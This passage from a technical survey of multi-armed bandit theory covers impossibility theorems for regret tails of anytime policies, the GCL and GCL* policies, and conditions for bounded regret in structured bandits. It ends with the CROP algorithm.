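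Audibert and colleagues had already obtained a bound of order 1/n in 2007, by replacing a multiple of log t in UCB-V with 3 log n. They also tried a bonus that depends only on how often the policy has played the arm, and not on the round. The resulting policy, PAC-UCB, takes a failure probability β as an input. With probability at least 1 − β, it plays each bad arm at most a fixed number of times, however long it runs. Otherwise, it may keep playing a bad arm forever, so its expected regret can be of order βn. The designer can choose a fixed β, such as 1/100, without knowing the horizon n, but a failure probability of 1/n requires β = 1/n, so the designer must know n.

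The 2007 paper ends with the conjecture that no policy that adapts to the horizon can have both logarithmic expected regret and a tail of order 1/n.

### The impossibility theorem

Salomon and Audibert confirmed the conjecture in 2011, first in a conference paper, *Deviations of Stochastic Bandit Regret*. The journal version appeared in 2014 as *Robustness of stochastic bandit policies*. Their theorem concerns two environments in Θ, θ = (ν_1, ..., ν_K) and θ′ = (ν′_1, ..., ν′_K), and an arm k such that

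(a) arm k has the same distribution in both: ν_k = ν′_k;

(b) arm k is the best arm in θ but not in θ′;

(c) in θ′, each arm ℓ ≠ k has a positive probability of producing a reward that is also possible in θ, i.e. P_θ′( (dν_ℓ/dν′_ℓ)(X_ℓ) > 0 ) > 0.

Here X_ℓ is a reward from arm ℓ, and dν_ℓ/dν′_ℓ is the likelihood ratio of θ to θ′. Condition (c) fails only if a single play of some other arm is certain to rule out θ whenever θ′ is true.

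Let f be a function that grows faster than every power of log n. The theorem then denies that any anytime policy can satisfy

P_θ( T_ℓ(n) ≥ C (log n)/Δ_ℓ² ) ≤ C̃ / f(n)

for all n ≥ 2, all environments in Θ with a unique best arm, and all arms ℓ that are not optimal. This is so even in the weak version, where C and C̃ may depend on the environment. Since n, √n and n^0.01 all grow faster than every power of log n, a tail of order 1/n^0.01 is already too much to ask for.

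Conditions (a) and (b) describe the problem in the two-environment example, where k is arm 2, θ is the low environment and θ′ is the high one. Restrictions on Θ can rule out such pairs, and under some of these restrictions Salomon and Audibert's GCL algorithms achieve the guarantee that is otherwise impossible by the theorem.

### Why the proof works

Suppose an anytime policy satisfies the guarantee in θ. In the weak version, we can absorb the gaps into C, so for every horizon N, the policy plays each arm other than k fewer than C log N times, except with probability C̃/f(N). We then take a large n and examine the policy much earlier, at round N = 4C log n.

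In θ, after the first N rounds, the policy has very probably played each arm other than k fewer than C log N times, which is of order log log n. Arm k has therefore had almost all of the N rounds, and so more than N/2 = 2C log n plays. This is already more than the C log n times that the policy may play a bad arm over all n rounds. These plays add no regret in θ, because arm k is the best arm there.

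In θ′ it is a failure, and the change of measure from the previous section gives a lower bound on its probability. Arm k has the same reward distribution in both environments (ν_k = ν′_k), so only the rewards of the other arms affect the likelihood ratio, and there are at most (K − 1)C log N of them. We assume for now that each of these rewards is at least η times as likely in θ′ as in θ, for some η between 0 and 1. Every record of this kind is then at least η^((K−1)C log N) times as likely in θ′ as in θ. Since η^(log N) = N^(log η), this factor is a fixed power of 1/N, and therefore of 1/log n.

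Pull counts never go down, so T_k(n) is at least T_k(N). In θ′ the policy has thus played the bad arm k more than C log n times by round n, with a probability of at least some constant times a fixed power of 1/log n. A bound of C̃/f(n) falls below this when n is large enough, so the policy breaks the promise in θ′. (If the constant C for θ′ is larger than the one for θ, the argument uses the larger one for both.)

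The proof uses the anytime assumption only once, when it applies the regret guarantee at round N to a run of length n. An anytime policy plays the first 110 rounds the same way whether the run lasts 110 rounds or a million. To keep its regret near log 110 in case the run stops there, it has to settle on an arm after a few tests. UCB-H, when given n = 1,000,000, does not need low regret at round 110, so it makes order log n tests before settling on an arm.

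Condition (c) as printed is slightly too weak for the theorem. Salomon and Audibert choose some η and keep only the records in which every likelihood ratio is at least η. If the rewards of the other arms pass this test with probability a in each play, they pass it C log N times in a row with probability a^(C log N), which is a power of 1/N. The proof then subtracts C̃/f(N), the probability that the policy's guarantee fails in θ. If f is a small power of N, the difference may be negative.

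A small example shows that the gap is real. Let arm 1 always pay 3/4. Let arm 2 pay 0 or 1 with equal probability in θ, and always 1 in θ′. All three conditions hold for k = 1. An anytime policy can play arm 2 until it first pays 0, then play arm 1 from then on. In θ′ it always plays the better arm. In θ it plays arm 2 more than C log n times with probability about 2^(−C log n), or n^(−0.69C), so a suitable C gives any power of 1/n. The theorem holds if we also assume that the likelihood ratio of θ′ to θ stays above some η > 0 for every reward that can occur in θ. The earlier two-environment example satisfies this assumption with η = 1/3.

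If Θ is the set of all lists of K distributions on [0, 1], it contains the two-environment example (with extra arms whose reward is always 0 if K is larger than 2), so no anytime policy can have a regret tail that falls faster than every power of 1/log n. UCB1(ρ) achieves any given power if ρ is large enough. No other anytime policy can improve on this except in the choice of power, even if it estimates variances, gaps or anything else about the rewards.

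Restarting UCB-H with longer and longer horizons does not get round the theorem, because the result is an anytime policy and the theorem applies to it. *What Doubling Tricks Can and Can’t Do for Multi-Armed Bandits* proves that geometrically growing horizons, such as doubling each time, cannot preserve the usual bounds on average regret for stochastic bandits. Squaring the horizon each time (2, 4, 16, 256 and so on) keeps the average regret logarithmic, because the last few phases dominate the sum. But the first phase long enough to lose more than C log n by itself has a length h that is at most about the square of a multiple of log n. UCB-H with horizon h gets stuck with a probability that is a power of 1/h, which is again a power of 1/log n.

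### The two-environment example in numbers

Each reward from arm 1 changes the likelihood ratio between the two environments by a factor of three, so a record with at most m plays of arm 1 is at least 3^(−m) times as likely in the high environment as in the low one.

An anytime policy that explores about as little as consistency allows has, with probability at least 1/2, played arm 1 fewer than 2 log N times by round N in the low environment. The lower bound for consistent policies there was 1.82 log N. With C = 2, the proof uses round N = 8 log n. For n equal to a million, this is round 110, and 2 log 110 is 9.4, so arm 1 has had at most nine plays. In the high environment, the probability of so few plays is at least (1/2) · 3^(−9), or about one in 39,000. When this happens, the policy has played arm 2, which is the wrong arm in that environment, at least 101 times in 110 rounds and has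 lost about 25. It was allowed 2 log n plays of the wrong arm in a million rounds, which is 27.

| Horizon n | Round N | Most plays of arm 1 by round N | Chance of the failure, at least | 1/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 55 | 8 | 1 in 13,000 | 1 in 10³ |
| 10⁶ | 110 | 9 | 1 in 39,000 | 1 in 10⁶ |
| 10¹² | 221 | 10 | 1 in 118,000 | 1 in 10¹² |
| 10²⁴ | 442 | 12 | 1 in 1.1 million | 1 in 10²⁴ |

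Squaring the horizon n adds only one or two to the number of test plays that protect the policy. At n = 1,000, the theorem's lower bound on the failure rate is below 1/n, so it does not rule out a failure rate of 1/n. At n = 1,000,000, the bound is about 25/n, and its ratio to 1/n grows without limit as n increases.

These figures depend heavily on C. A policy that makes up to 10 log N tests by round N has a failure rate of at least about N^(−11), where N = 40 log n. That bound does not exceed 1/n until n is around 10³⁹, which is longer than any practical run. The theorem rules out a kind of guarantee, but it does not imply that a cautious anytime policy will often fail at realistic horizons. For UCB1, the runs of zeros computed above are extremely improbable because its bonus is large.

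Salomon and Audibert's simulations are consistent with this. They ran each policy 100,000 times on problems such as two Bernoulli arms with means 0.6 and 0.5, and compared the distributions of regret at horizons of 100 and 1,000. UCB-H(ρ), which is UCB-H with ρ log n in the bonus, did consistently but slightly better than UCB1(ρ), both in average regret and in the tail. The two behaved almost alike when ρ was large or the best arm could not have an unlucky start.

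The choice of ρ often mattered more. For horizons up to 10⁸, values between 0.2 and 0.5 generally gave lower average regret than 0.5, although in theory the regret of such policies eventually grows like a power of n. The power is so small that this growth hardly differs from logarithmic growth at these horizons. But raising ρ from 0.2 to 0.5 could greatly reduce the regret of the worst runs in difficult problems, while giving worse results in easy ones. A user who tunes ρ for the lowest average regret may therefore unknowingly choose a value that gives very high regret in the worst runs.

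### The limit for policies that know the horizon

Even a policy that knows n cannot make the probability of large regret fall arbitrarily fast as n grows. Salomon and Audibert's second impossibility theorem drops condition (a). It assumes only that arm k is best in θ but not in θ′, and that in θ′ all arms, including k, can produce rewards that are plausible in θ. If f grows faster than every power of n, then under these conditions no policy, even one that knows n, can guarantee that the probability of playing a bad arm ℓ at least C(log n)/Δ_ℓ² times is below C̃/f(n).

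The proof uses round N = KC log n, by which time at least one of the K arms has been played at least C log n times. In θ this is almost certainly arm k, because any other arm would be a bad arm with too many plays. The proof then changes the measure to θ′. This time the rewards of all the arms may help distinguish θ from θ′, but there are only order log n of them, so the likelihood falls by a factor of at most a constant to the power log n, which is a fixed power of n. In θ′ the policy therefore plays the bad arm k at least C log n times with probability at least some power of 1/n. The gap in the first theorem does not recur, because f grows faster than every power of n and the subtracted term is negligible.

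The probability that UCB-H has large regret falls as a power of 1/n, which is the best possible kind of tail. UCB1's tail is likewise the best possible kind among anytime policies. In general, neither policy can have the exponentially small tails that averages of independent rewards have.

This second theorem is about pull counts, and it does not automatically apply to realised regret, because a policy that plays a bad arm too often may happen to collect good rewards from it and so incur no regret. Salomon and Audibert show that if f grows no faster than some power of n, the weak guarantees for pull counts and for realised regret are equivalent, because the probability of enough luck to offset the bad pulls is no larger than that of the failures in question. The first theorem therefore also holds for realised regret. The second concerns functions f that grow faster than any power, for which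 such luck is no longer negligible, and Salomon and Audibert say only that they believe the impossibility still holds in general.

In the two-environment example, suppose a horizon policy keeps its realised regret in the low environment below a multiple of log n, except with a probability smaller than every power of 1/n. In that environment, each play of arm 1 raises the realised regret by 1/2 if it pays 0 and lowers it by 1/2 if it pays 1. Suppose also that the first M rewards from arm 1 are all 0, where M is a large multiple of log n. If the policy makes all M plays, its realised regret reaches M/2, which is well above the threshold, and later plays of arm 1 are unlikely to bring it back down. This run of zeros has probability (3/4)^M, which is a power of 1/n, but the policy may exceed the threshold only with a much smaller probability. So when arm 1 starts this way, the policy almost always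 plays it fewer than M times.

The policy must then react the same way to the same zeros in the high environment, where they have probability (1/4)^M, again a power of 1/n. But there the benchmark includes all of arm 1's later rewards, which average 3/4, while the policy collects 1/2 per round from arm 2, so its realised regret is about n/4. The conjecture is therefore true for this example, and for the class of all distributions on [0, 1], which contains it.

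### How much depends on the threshold

Both theorems concern the probability that regret exceeds a multiple of log n. This threshold is natural because average regret is of the same order, but not knowing the horizon weakens the possible guarantees most at this threshold.

The proof for anytime policies also works for other levels of regret. Suppose again that in the low environment a policy has played arm 1 fewer than C log N times by round N with probability at least 1/2. Then in the high environment it has spent nearly all of the first N rounds on arm 2 with probability at least (1/2) · N^(−1.1C), for every N. A regret of x takes a little over 4x rounds to build up, so the probability of a regret above x is at least of order x^(−1.1C), whatever the final horizon. This lower bound has the same form as Audibert and colleagues' upper bound of about z^(−ζ) for UCB-V.

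With such a tail, the probability that regret exceeds C log n is a power of 1/log n, while the probability that it exceeds √n is a power of 1/n. With ζ = 2, for example, UCB-V's regret exceeds √n with probability roughly 1/n, even though the policy does not know n. For losses on this scale, an anytime policy has the same kind of guarantee as a horizon policy, with a different exponent. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi call anytime strategies "surprisingly weaker" than those that use the horizon. This is true for regret a few times the average, but much less so for regret that is a sizeable fraction of n, which is usually what people mean by a disaster.

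Raising the threshold from log n to (log n)² does not help much, however. A policy can now make about C(log t)² tests by round t instead of C log t, but the dangerous round is now of order (log n)², and by then the policy has made only about C(2 log log n)² tests. The chance that all of them give misleading results is about 3^(−C(2 log log n)²), which for large n is still greater than any fixed power of 1/n. The same holds if the threshold is any other fixed power of log n. To get a tail of order 1/n without knowing n, one has to accept regret that grows faster than every fixed power of log n.

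Later work lets the threshold for large regret vary. *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits* (2023) derives the best possible tail probability for regret above a general threshold x, and finds that in the instance-dependent case this probability changes when the policy does not know the horizon. *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* (2021) describes the tail for regret beyond (log n)^(1+ε), for small ε > 0, and leaves deviations on the scale of log n to future work.

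## Knowledge that lets an algorithm tell environments apart (2011 to 2020)

The impossibility theorem for anytime policies applies only if Θ contains two environments that give some arm k the same reward distribution, but k is the best arm in only one of them. If the designer knows enough to exclude such pairs, an anytime policy can sometimes make large regret as unlikely as UCB-H does. Salomon and Audibert constructed a policy called GCL ("greatest confidence level") for this purpose.

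### The GCL policy

GCL works as follows.

1. Play each arm once.
2. Discard every environment under which one of these first rewards is infinitely less likely than under some other environment in Θ. For instance, if arm 1 has just paid 0, discard the environments in which it never pays 0.
3. In every later round, consider for each arm k the remaining environments in which k is best. Find the one whose distribution for arm k is closest to the rewards seen from k so far, and play the arm with the smallest value of T_k × (distance)².

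The distance is the largest difference, over all x, between the observed share of rewards that are at most x and the probability of such a reward in the environment. If an arm's rewards are only 0 or 1, this is the difference between the observed average and the mean. Multiplying the squared distance by T_k, the number of plays, measures the strength of the evidence against the environment. By Massart's inequality, if the environment is the true one, then after s plays of an arm, s × (distance)² exceeds y with probability at most 2e^(−2y). A small index therefore means that the arm's rewards are compatible with its being the best arm.

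Salomon and Audibert proved that GCL has the strong tail guarantee when Θ is finite and contains no troublesome pair. More exactly, for any θ and θ′ in Θ and any arm k that is best in θ but not in θ′, either k must have different distributions in the two environments, or one play of some other arm must be certain to rule out θ whenever θ′ is true. Then for every β > 0 there are constants C and C̃ such that

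P_θ( T_k(n) ≥ C (log n)/Δ_k² ) ≤ C̃ / n^β

for every environment with a unique best arm, every inferior arm k and every n ≥ 2. The policy itself contains neither β nor n.

The proof sets x = ((β + 1)/2) log n. Massart's inequality, applied to all K arms and all pull counts up to n, shows that the number of pulls times the squared distance between an arm's empirical and true distributions stays below x for every arm, except with probability at most 2K/n^β. The best arm's index then stays below x. For an inferior arm k, let δ_k be the distance from its true distribution to the nearest one that would make it best. After T_k pulls, its index is at least (√T_k · δ_k − √x)², which exceeds x once T_k is above 4x/δ_k². GCL therefore plays arm k at most 2(β + 1)(log n)/δ_k² + 1 times. In a finite class the distances δ_k have a positive minimum, so one constant C works for every environment.

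The two-environment example breaks the theorem's condition, and GCL fails there. Arm 2's rewards of 1/2 fit the low environment perfectly, so its index is always 0. Arm 1's first reward is 0 or 1, which gives it an index of 9/16 or 1/16 when compared with a mean of 3/4. Both exceed arm 2's index, so GCL plays arm 2 from then on, and its regret in the high environment is about n/4. UCB1 has logarithmic average regret there, despite its weakness in the tail.

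Now let arm 2 pay 1 with probability 0.5 in the low environment and 0.6 in the high one, and otherwise 0. In the high environment, arm 2's index grows by about 1/100 per play, while arm 1's index averages 3/16 however often GCL plays it. After a few dozen plays of arm 2, GCL returns to it only when arm 1 has had unusually poor or unusually good results. (The proof's bound is much looser: for β = 1 and n = 10,000 it allows 3,685 plays.)

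### Infinite classes

Salomon and Audibert explain why the same method does not work in general for infinite classes. Even if the first rewards rule out a troublesome environment θ, Θ may contain other environments arbitrarily close to θ that those rewards do not rule out. The distances δ_k then have no positive minimum.

The discarding step can also remove the true distribution. Suppose an arm's rewards may be uniform on [0, 1] or may always equal some fixed number x, and Θ allows every x. If the first reward is 0.37, the hypothesis that every reward is 0.37 makes it infinitely more likely than the uniform distribution does. The same holds for any other first reward, so GCL would always discard the uniform distribution, even when it is the true one. In a finite class, this error has probability zero.

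The third reason is that GCL discards an environment only if a reward has a likelihood ratio of exactly zero. GCL keeps it even if the ratio is one in a billion, which would also be a good reason to doubt the environment. How small a ratio should count is a matter of statistical judgement, and GCL has no rule for deciding this.

For arms that pay 0 or 1 with means of at least some γ > 0, no single reward of 1 can rule anything out, so the discarding step is unnecessary. Salomon and Audibert call the simplified policy GCL-B. It plays the arm with the smallest value of T_k times the squared difference between the arm's average and the nearest mean that it could have as the best arm. Let d_k be the difference between arm k's true mean and the nearest such mean. For every β > 0, there are constants C and C̃ such that, for all environments in Θ,

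P_θ( T_k(n) ≥ C (log n)/d_k² ) ≤ C̃ / n^β.

Here d_k replaces the gap Δ_k because the difficulty depends on how hard it is to tell environments apart, not on the size of the loss. If d_k is zero, the bound gives no guarantee. Salomon and Audibert also prove a converse. Suppose d_k can be arbitrarily small among the environments in which k is not best. Then no anytime policy has a single constant C such that, in every environment, the probability that some inferior arm is played at least C log n times falls faster than every power of 1/log n.

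This converse is a more serious limitation when d_k can approach zero while the gap Δ stays large than when both shrink together. As an example of the second case, suppose two coins have heads probabilities p and 1 − p, where p is anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9 except 1/2. The worse coin has d_k = Δ/2, which can be arbitrarily small, so the converse applies. However, when the coins are almost alike, no policy could keep plays of the worse coin to C log n, even if it knew n. GCL-B still guarantees at most 4C(log n)/Δ² such plays with high probability, which is as much as one could reasonably ask.

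### Knowing the best mean

A designer may know how good the best option is without knowing which option it is. If μ∗ is the same throughout Θ, an arm whose distribution has mean μ∗ is best in every environment where it has that distribution, so no troublesome pair exists. GCL* is the version of GCL for this case. It plays the arm with the smallest value of

T_k · (μ∗ − average reward of arm k)²,

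and counts the difference as zero if the average is above μ∗. For every β > 0, it plays each inferior arm at most 2(β + 1)(log n)/Δ_k² + 1 times, except with probability at most 2K/n^β. This holds for all distributions on [0, 1] with the given best mean, although there are infinitely many.

GCL* can recover from an unlucky start much sooner than UCB1. Suppose the designer knows only that the best mean is 3/4, and the environment is the high one from the two-environment example. If arm 1 begins with m zeros, its GCL* index is 9m/16. Arm 2's index grows by 1/16 per play, so GCL* returns to arm 1 after about 9m plays of arm 2. UCB1 returns only around round e^(m/8). After 100 zeros, GCL* would wait about 900 rounds and UCB1 about 270,000.

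Under GCL*, the loss from starting with m zeros is therefore only about 9m/4, and the probability of such a start is 4^(−m). The loss from such a start exceeds C log n with probability about n^(−0.6C), which is a power of 1/n, and the policy does not need n as an input to achieve this.

Salomon and Audibert also included GCL* in their 100,000-run simulations of UCB1(ρ) and UCB-H(ρ). The problems had two to five arms, with Bernoulli, uniform or constant rewards. GCL* has no parameter to tune. They tried the full range of ρ for the other two algorithms, and GCL* had much lower average regret than even the best ρ in every comparison but one. The exception had only 100 rounds, with a Bernoulli arm of mean 0.6 and a second arm that always gives a reward of 0.5.

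The exception probably occurs because the constant arm's reward is so close to the best mean. If the Bernoulli arm starts with a 0, which happens in 40% of runs, its index is 0.36. The constant arm's index grows by only 0.01 per play, so GCL* plays it 36 times, more than a third of the run, before returning to the Bernoulli arm.

GCL* had a thinner regret tail than all the UCB policies when the best arm could not have an unlucky start. In harder problems, its tail was generally thinner than those of UCB policies with ρ = 0.2 and about the same as those of UCB policies with ρ = 0.5. Salomon and Audibert conclude that knowing μ∗ was more useful than knowing the horizon.

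In all these runs the policy had the exact value of μ∗. If the arms had means 0.6 and 0.5 but GCL* were given 0.7 as the best mean, it would play the worse arm in one round out of five forever, because this keeps the two indices level.

### Regret that stops growing

GCL* never stops exploring, even with the correct μ∗. The best arm's average keeps falling below μ∗ by chance, and its index eventually exceeds any fixed level, so the policy plays an inferior arm again. The number of these plays grows roughly like log log n, by the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far averages stray over an infinite run.

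They would end if the policy compared the averages with a number slightly below μ∗ but above every other arm's mean. The best arm's average falls below such a threshold only finitely often. But the designer must know something about the gap to place the threshold safely.

Lai and Robbins had already found in 1984 that this kind of knowledge can keep expected regret bounded for ever. Bubeck, Perchet and Rigollet (2013), in *Bounded regret in stochastic multi-armed bandits*, worked out how the bound depends on the gap. Let there be two arms, and let the designer know both μ∗ and Δ but not which arm is better. After playing each arm once, their policy checks whether the higher average is above the midpoint μ∗ − Δ/2. If so, it plays that arm. If not, it plays both arms once and checks again. Its expected regret is at most

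Δ + 16/Δ,

however long it runs. The result covers normal rewards with variance at most 1 and rewards from any interval of length at most 2.

The proof bounds the number of times the worse arm is played. The first play is part of the set-up. Some later plays happen because the worse arm's average is above the midpoint. After t plays of that arm, the probability of this is at most e^(−tΔ²/8), and summing over t gives at most 8/Δ² such plays on average. Each remaining play is paired with a play of the better arm and happens when the better arm's average is at or below the midpoint. The same calculation gives at most 8/Δ² of these on average. The total is therefore at most 1 + 16/Δ², and multiplying it by Δ gives the bound.

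For rewards between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality improves the bound to Δ + 4/Δ. With means of 0.6 and 0.5, Δ is 0.1 and the bound is 40.1. The long-run lower bound for a policy without this knowledge, 4.9 log n, exceeds 40.1 once n passes about 3,600.

No policy can improve on the order 1/Δ. Bubeck and colleagues consider normal arms with means 0 and −Δ in one environment and the reverse in the other. Even a policy that saw both rewards in every round would need about 1/Δ² rounds to tell which arm was which, and would lose a fraction of Δ in each of them. (Their theorem states a lower bound of 1/(4Δ) for every n. It can only hold up to a constant and for large n, because after one round the regret is at most Δ.)

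Knowing only the gap is not enough to keep regret bounded. If arm 1 always gives a reward of 0 and arm 2 has a mean of either Δ or −Δ, with normal noise of variance 1, then over n rounds every policy has regret at least log(nΔ²/2)/(4Δ) in one of the two environments. The two-environment example, where the designer knows that the gap is 1/4, has the same structure.

A designer who knows μ∗ may have only a lower bound ε on the gap. Using ε in place of Δ in the two-arm policy is safe but can be expensive, because the threshold moves close to the best arm's own mean. For Δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the argument above gives a bound of about 8,080 instead of 160. Bubeck and colleagues therefore also designed a randomised policy for any number of arms. When all the averages are below μ∗ − ε/2, it picks an arm with a probability proportional to 1/(μ∗ − average)², so that arms that look much worse get few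 plays. Its regret is at most

Σ { Δ_k + (32/Δ_k) log(7/ε) },

summed over the inferior arms (for ε ≤ 1). With the same numbers and two arms, this is about 2,100. The dependence on ε is now only logarithmic, so a cautious guess at the gap costs much less.

### When the best arm's rewards are enough

Lattimore and Munos gave a more general condition for bounded regret that doesn't require knowing μ∗ or Δ. In their model, an unknown parameter θ determines the means of all the arms. The designer knows how each mean depends on θ, and knows a bound on the noise, but not the exact reward distributions.

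The UCB-S policy keeps a set of plausible parameters, the values of θ for which every arm's mean lies within a confidence interval around its observed average. It then plays the arm with the highest mean that any parameter in this set allows. Its expected regret grows at most logarithmically with the number of rounds.

The regret of UCB-S stays bounded if, for some ε > 0, the best arm under the true parameter is also best under every parameter in Θ that puts that arm's mean within ε of its true value. This condition means that a precise enough estimate of the best arm's mean shows that the arm is best. When ε is small, the bound is roughly of order Σ log(1/ε)/Δ_k, where the sum is over the suboptimal arms k.

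UCB-S plays each inferior arm at most about log t times in t rounds, so the best arm gets nearly all the plays. After order 1/ε² rounds, up to a logarithmic factor, the policy has estimated the best arm's mean to within ε, and the same arm is then best under every plausible parameter. After that, UCB-S plays an inferior arm only if a confidence interval does not contain the true mean or the best arm has been played unusually few times. The probabilities of these events fall fast enough with t that their sum over all rounds is finite.

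In their advertising problem, buying nothing has mean 0 and buying the advertisement has an unknown mean θ. If θ = 0.5, any parameter within 0.5 of the truth is positive, so buying is still the better choice. The condition therefore holds with ε = 0.5. With noise of variance 1, the theorem bounds the regret by about 488 for all n, whereas the general logarithmic bound exceeds this after about 2,000 weeks.

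If θ is negative, buying nothing is best, but its mean is 0 under every parameter and no ε works. Lattimore and Munos proved a near-converse for such cases. Suppose arm 1 has the same mean under θ₁ and θ₂, but is better than arm 2 by Δ under θ₁ and worse by Δ under θ₂. With normal noise of variance 1,

E_θ₂[R_n] ≥ (nΔ/2) · exp(−4Δ E_θ₁[R_n]) − E_θ₁[R_n],

where R_n is the pseudo-regret. Suppose a company buys an advertisement that loses 1 per week at most once on average, however long it stays in business. Then if the advertisement would in fact have earned 1 per week, the company's expected regret is at least 0.009n − 1. To keep regret bounded for profitable advertisements, it must accept logarithmic regret for unprofitable ones.

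The difficulty disappears if the two advertisements instead have mean returns max(θ, 0) and max(−θ, 0), so that for any nonzero θ one is profitable and the other breaks even. If the first has a mean return of 0.3 per week, every θ that puts its mean strictly between 0 and 0.6 is positive and makes it the better choice. The same argument applies to the second when θ is negative. UCB-S therefore has bounded regret for every θ except 0, where both advertisements are equally good. The company knows neither the best mean nor the gap, but it does know that an advertisement with a positive mean return must be the better one.

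In simulations averaged over 500 runs, UCB-S usually had lower regret than ordinary UCB. In one class, UCB did slightly better for negative θ, where knowing the structure does not help and the wider confidence intervals of UCB-S increase its regret.

### A disputed lower bound

Neither theorem covers cases where other parameters put the best arm's mean arbitrarily close to its true value but never equal to it. One such case determines how much it helps to know μ∗ without knowing the gap. In the base environment, arm 1 has mean 0 and arm 2 has mean −1. In each of the others, arm 1 has mean −Δ and arm 2 has mean 0, for some Δ between 0 and 1. The best mean is 0 in every environment.

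Bubeck and colleagues state as a theorem that, for every policy, either the regret in the base environment or Δ times the regret in one of the other environments in this class is at least ½ log(n/139). They conclude from this that knowing μ∗ alone does not allow a regret of order 1/Δ. Lattimore and Munos contradict the theorem with a policy whose regret is bounded in the base environment and of order (1/Δ) log log(1/Δ) in the others. Both quantities in the theorem are then at most of order log log n.

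The conflict arises because the lower-bound proof omits a factor of Δ. In an environment with gap Δ, regret is Δ times the number of wrong plays, so Δ times the regret is Δ² times that number. The proof weights the wrong plays by only Δ, so it gives a lower bound on the regret itself. That bound is unsurprising, since regret can be of order √n when Δ is allowed to shrink with n. With the correct weight of Δ², the argument gives only a constant lower bound.

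So a designer who knows μ∗ but not the gap can have bounded regret in every environment of this class. Whether the regret can be as low as order 1/Δ is unsettled. Lattimore and Munos did not know if the factor log log(1/Δ) was necessary, and they suggested that the original claim might hold in the worst case for a symmetric version of the problem.

UCB-S has logarithmic regret in the base environment. However precisely it has estimated arm 1's mean, a tiny positive Δ remains plausible, in which case arm 2 would be better by Δ. Because UCB-S is optimistic, it keeps returning to arm 2, incurring regret of 1 per play to avoid a possible regret of Δ per round. The policy of Lattimore and Munos favours arm 1 in doubtful cases, where a mistake adds little regret.

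This works because the possible loss shrinks in proportion to the difference in means that the policy has to detect. Suppose instead that an alternative environment changes the best arm's mean by only δ but makes another arm better by a fixed gap g. Lattimore and Munos proved that a policy with bounded regret in the original environment then has regret of at least order g/δ² in the alternative. This bound grows without limit as δ tends to zero.

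### Ignoring arms that cannot be best

With more than two arms, the best arm's rewards may rule out some of the other arms but not all of them. Gupta, Chaudhari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Translate Classical Bandit Algorithms to the Structured Bandit Setting*, call an arm competitive if, for any margin, however small, some parameter value makes that arm the best while keeping the true best arm's mean within that margin of its true value. Estimating that mean more precisely therefore never rules out a competitive arm.

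Their method uses the same set of plausible parameters as UCB-S. In each round it keeps only the arms that are best for at least one parameter in the set, and chooses among them with an ordinary bandit policy. The UCB version is called UCB-C, and the Thompson sampling version is called TS-C. An excluded arm can return later if the set changes. They proved that both policies play each competitive inferior arm order log n times on average and each non-competitive arm only a bounded number of times. Regret is therefore bounded if the best arm is the only competitive one.

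One example has three arms and a parameter θ between 0 and 6. Arm 2's mean is the same for every θ from 2 to 4. If the true value is 3, arm 2 is best, and a policy cannot tell from arm 2's rewards where in this range θ lies. Arm 1 is competitive because it is best for some values in the range. The policies soon stop playing arm 3, which is best for none of them. When θ is outside this range, regret is bounded.

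In simulations of 50,000 rounds with two arms, UCB-S had the lowest regret of the policies tested when θ was 2.75, but did worse than ordinary UCB when θ was 3.25. UCB-S picks the arm with the highest conceivable mean, which may not be the best arm. UCB-C did at least as well as UCB for every θ tested, and TS-C was best for most values. Gupta and colleagues also tested policies on film ratings from the MovieLens dataset, with 18 genres as the arms and 106 combinations of age and occupation as the possible values of θ. UCB-C and TS-C had much lower regret there too than the ordinary versions of UCB and Thompson sampling, which don't use the structure.

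When θ has finitely many possible parameter values, these policies have bounded regret whenever some consistent policy does, because each arm's mean also takes finitely many values, so distinct means differ by at least some fixed amount. Gupta and colleagues claim the same result for every countable class, but their argument uses the smallest of a set of positive differences. An infinite set may have no smallest difference, for example when θ can be any rational number, and the ambiguous cases of Lattimore and Munos can then occur again.

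UCB-C can also ignore an arm that would have provided useful information. In another example, arm 3 is never best but has mean 1 if θ is below 3 and mean 4 otherwise, so a few plays would narrow down θ considerably. Gupta and colleagues add a variant that plays the most informative arm with probability γ/t^d in round t, for some d > 1. These probabilities have a finite sum, so the extra exploration adds only bounded regret.

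### The finite-time price of asymptotic optimality

Occasional extra plays do not achieve the optimal constant of Graves and Lai when ruling out alternatives with the least regret requires playing a poor but informative arm. The policies that do achieve it usually include forced plays of every arm at a slowly increasing rate, in case the current best estimate is wrong, so their regret keeps growing even when it could have stayed bounded. For finite classes, Jun and Zhang found a policy with both advantages, called CROP ("crush optimism with pessimism").

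They explain the idea with three environments and five arms, which have the following means.

| Environment | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | Arm 3 | Arm 4 | Arm 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0 |
| C | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If B is true, arm 2 is best and has the same mean in A, so the policy must play another arm to rule out A. With normal noise of variance 1, this takes 32 log n plays of arm 4, which add about 24 log n to the regret. Each play of arm 1 adds only 0.01, but ruling out A with arm 1 takes 5,000 log n plays, which add 50 log n.

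Now suppose C is true, but early noise makes B look most likely. A policy that follows its best guess plays arm 4, which rules out A. But arm 4 has the same mean in B and C, so the policy can keep playing it forever without ruling out B. Algorithms usually avoid this problem through forced exploration.

CROP instead picks the plausible environment whose best arm has the lowest mean, here C, and plays the arm that would be most useful if C were true, which is arm 5. If C is true, this rules out both A and B. If B is true, arm 5's low rewards rule out C, and the policy then correctly tests arm 4. Each step either plays an arm that suits the true environment or rules out a false one.

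Jun and Zhang proved that CROP's expected regret is at most a constant times

C(θ) log n + P log log n + a term that does not grow with n,

where C(θ) is the minimum cost in the lower bound of Graves and Lai. If C(θ) is zero, P is zero as well and the regret is bounded. The bounded term depends on the number of arms worth testing and not on the total number of arms. This can matter a great deal in their cheating-code example, where forced exploration must try all the ordinary arms and CROP needs only the few that carry the code.

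The log log n term comes from choosing how to explore. Suppose the class also contains an environment D that agrees with B except that arm 5 has mean 0.5. Arm 2 is best in both, with mean 0.99, and the policy still has to rule out A. In D, ruling out A with arm 5 adds about 4 log n to the regret, while using arm 4 adds 24 log n. The policy has to play arm 5 to find out whether this lower-regret test is available, although in B that arm gives no evidence against A. CROP plays it on the order of log log n times. Jun and Zhang proved that in a similar class any policy with regret below a fixed power n^u, where u < 1, must sometimes play an arm at least on the order of log log n times even though the optimal solution assigns it no plays.

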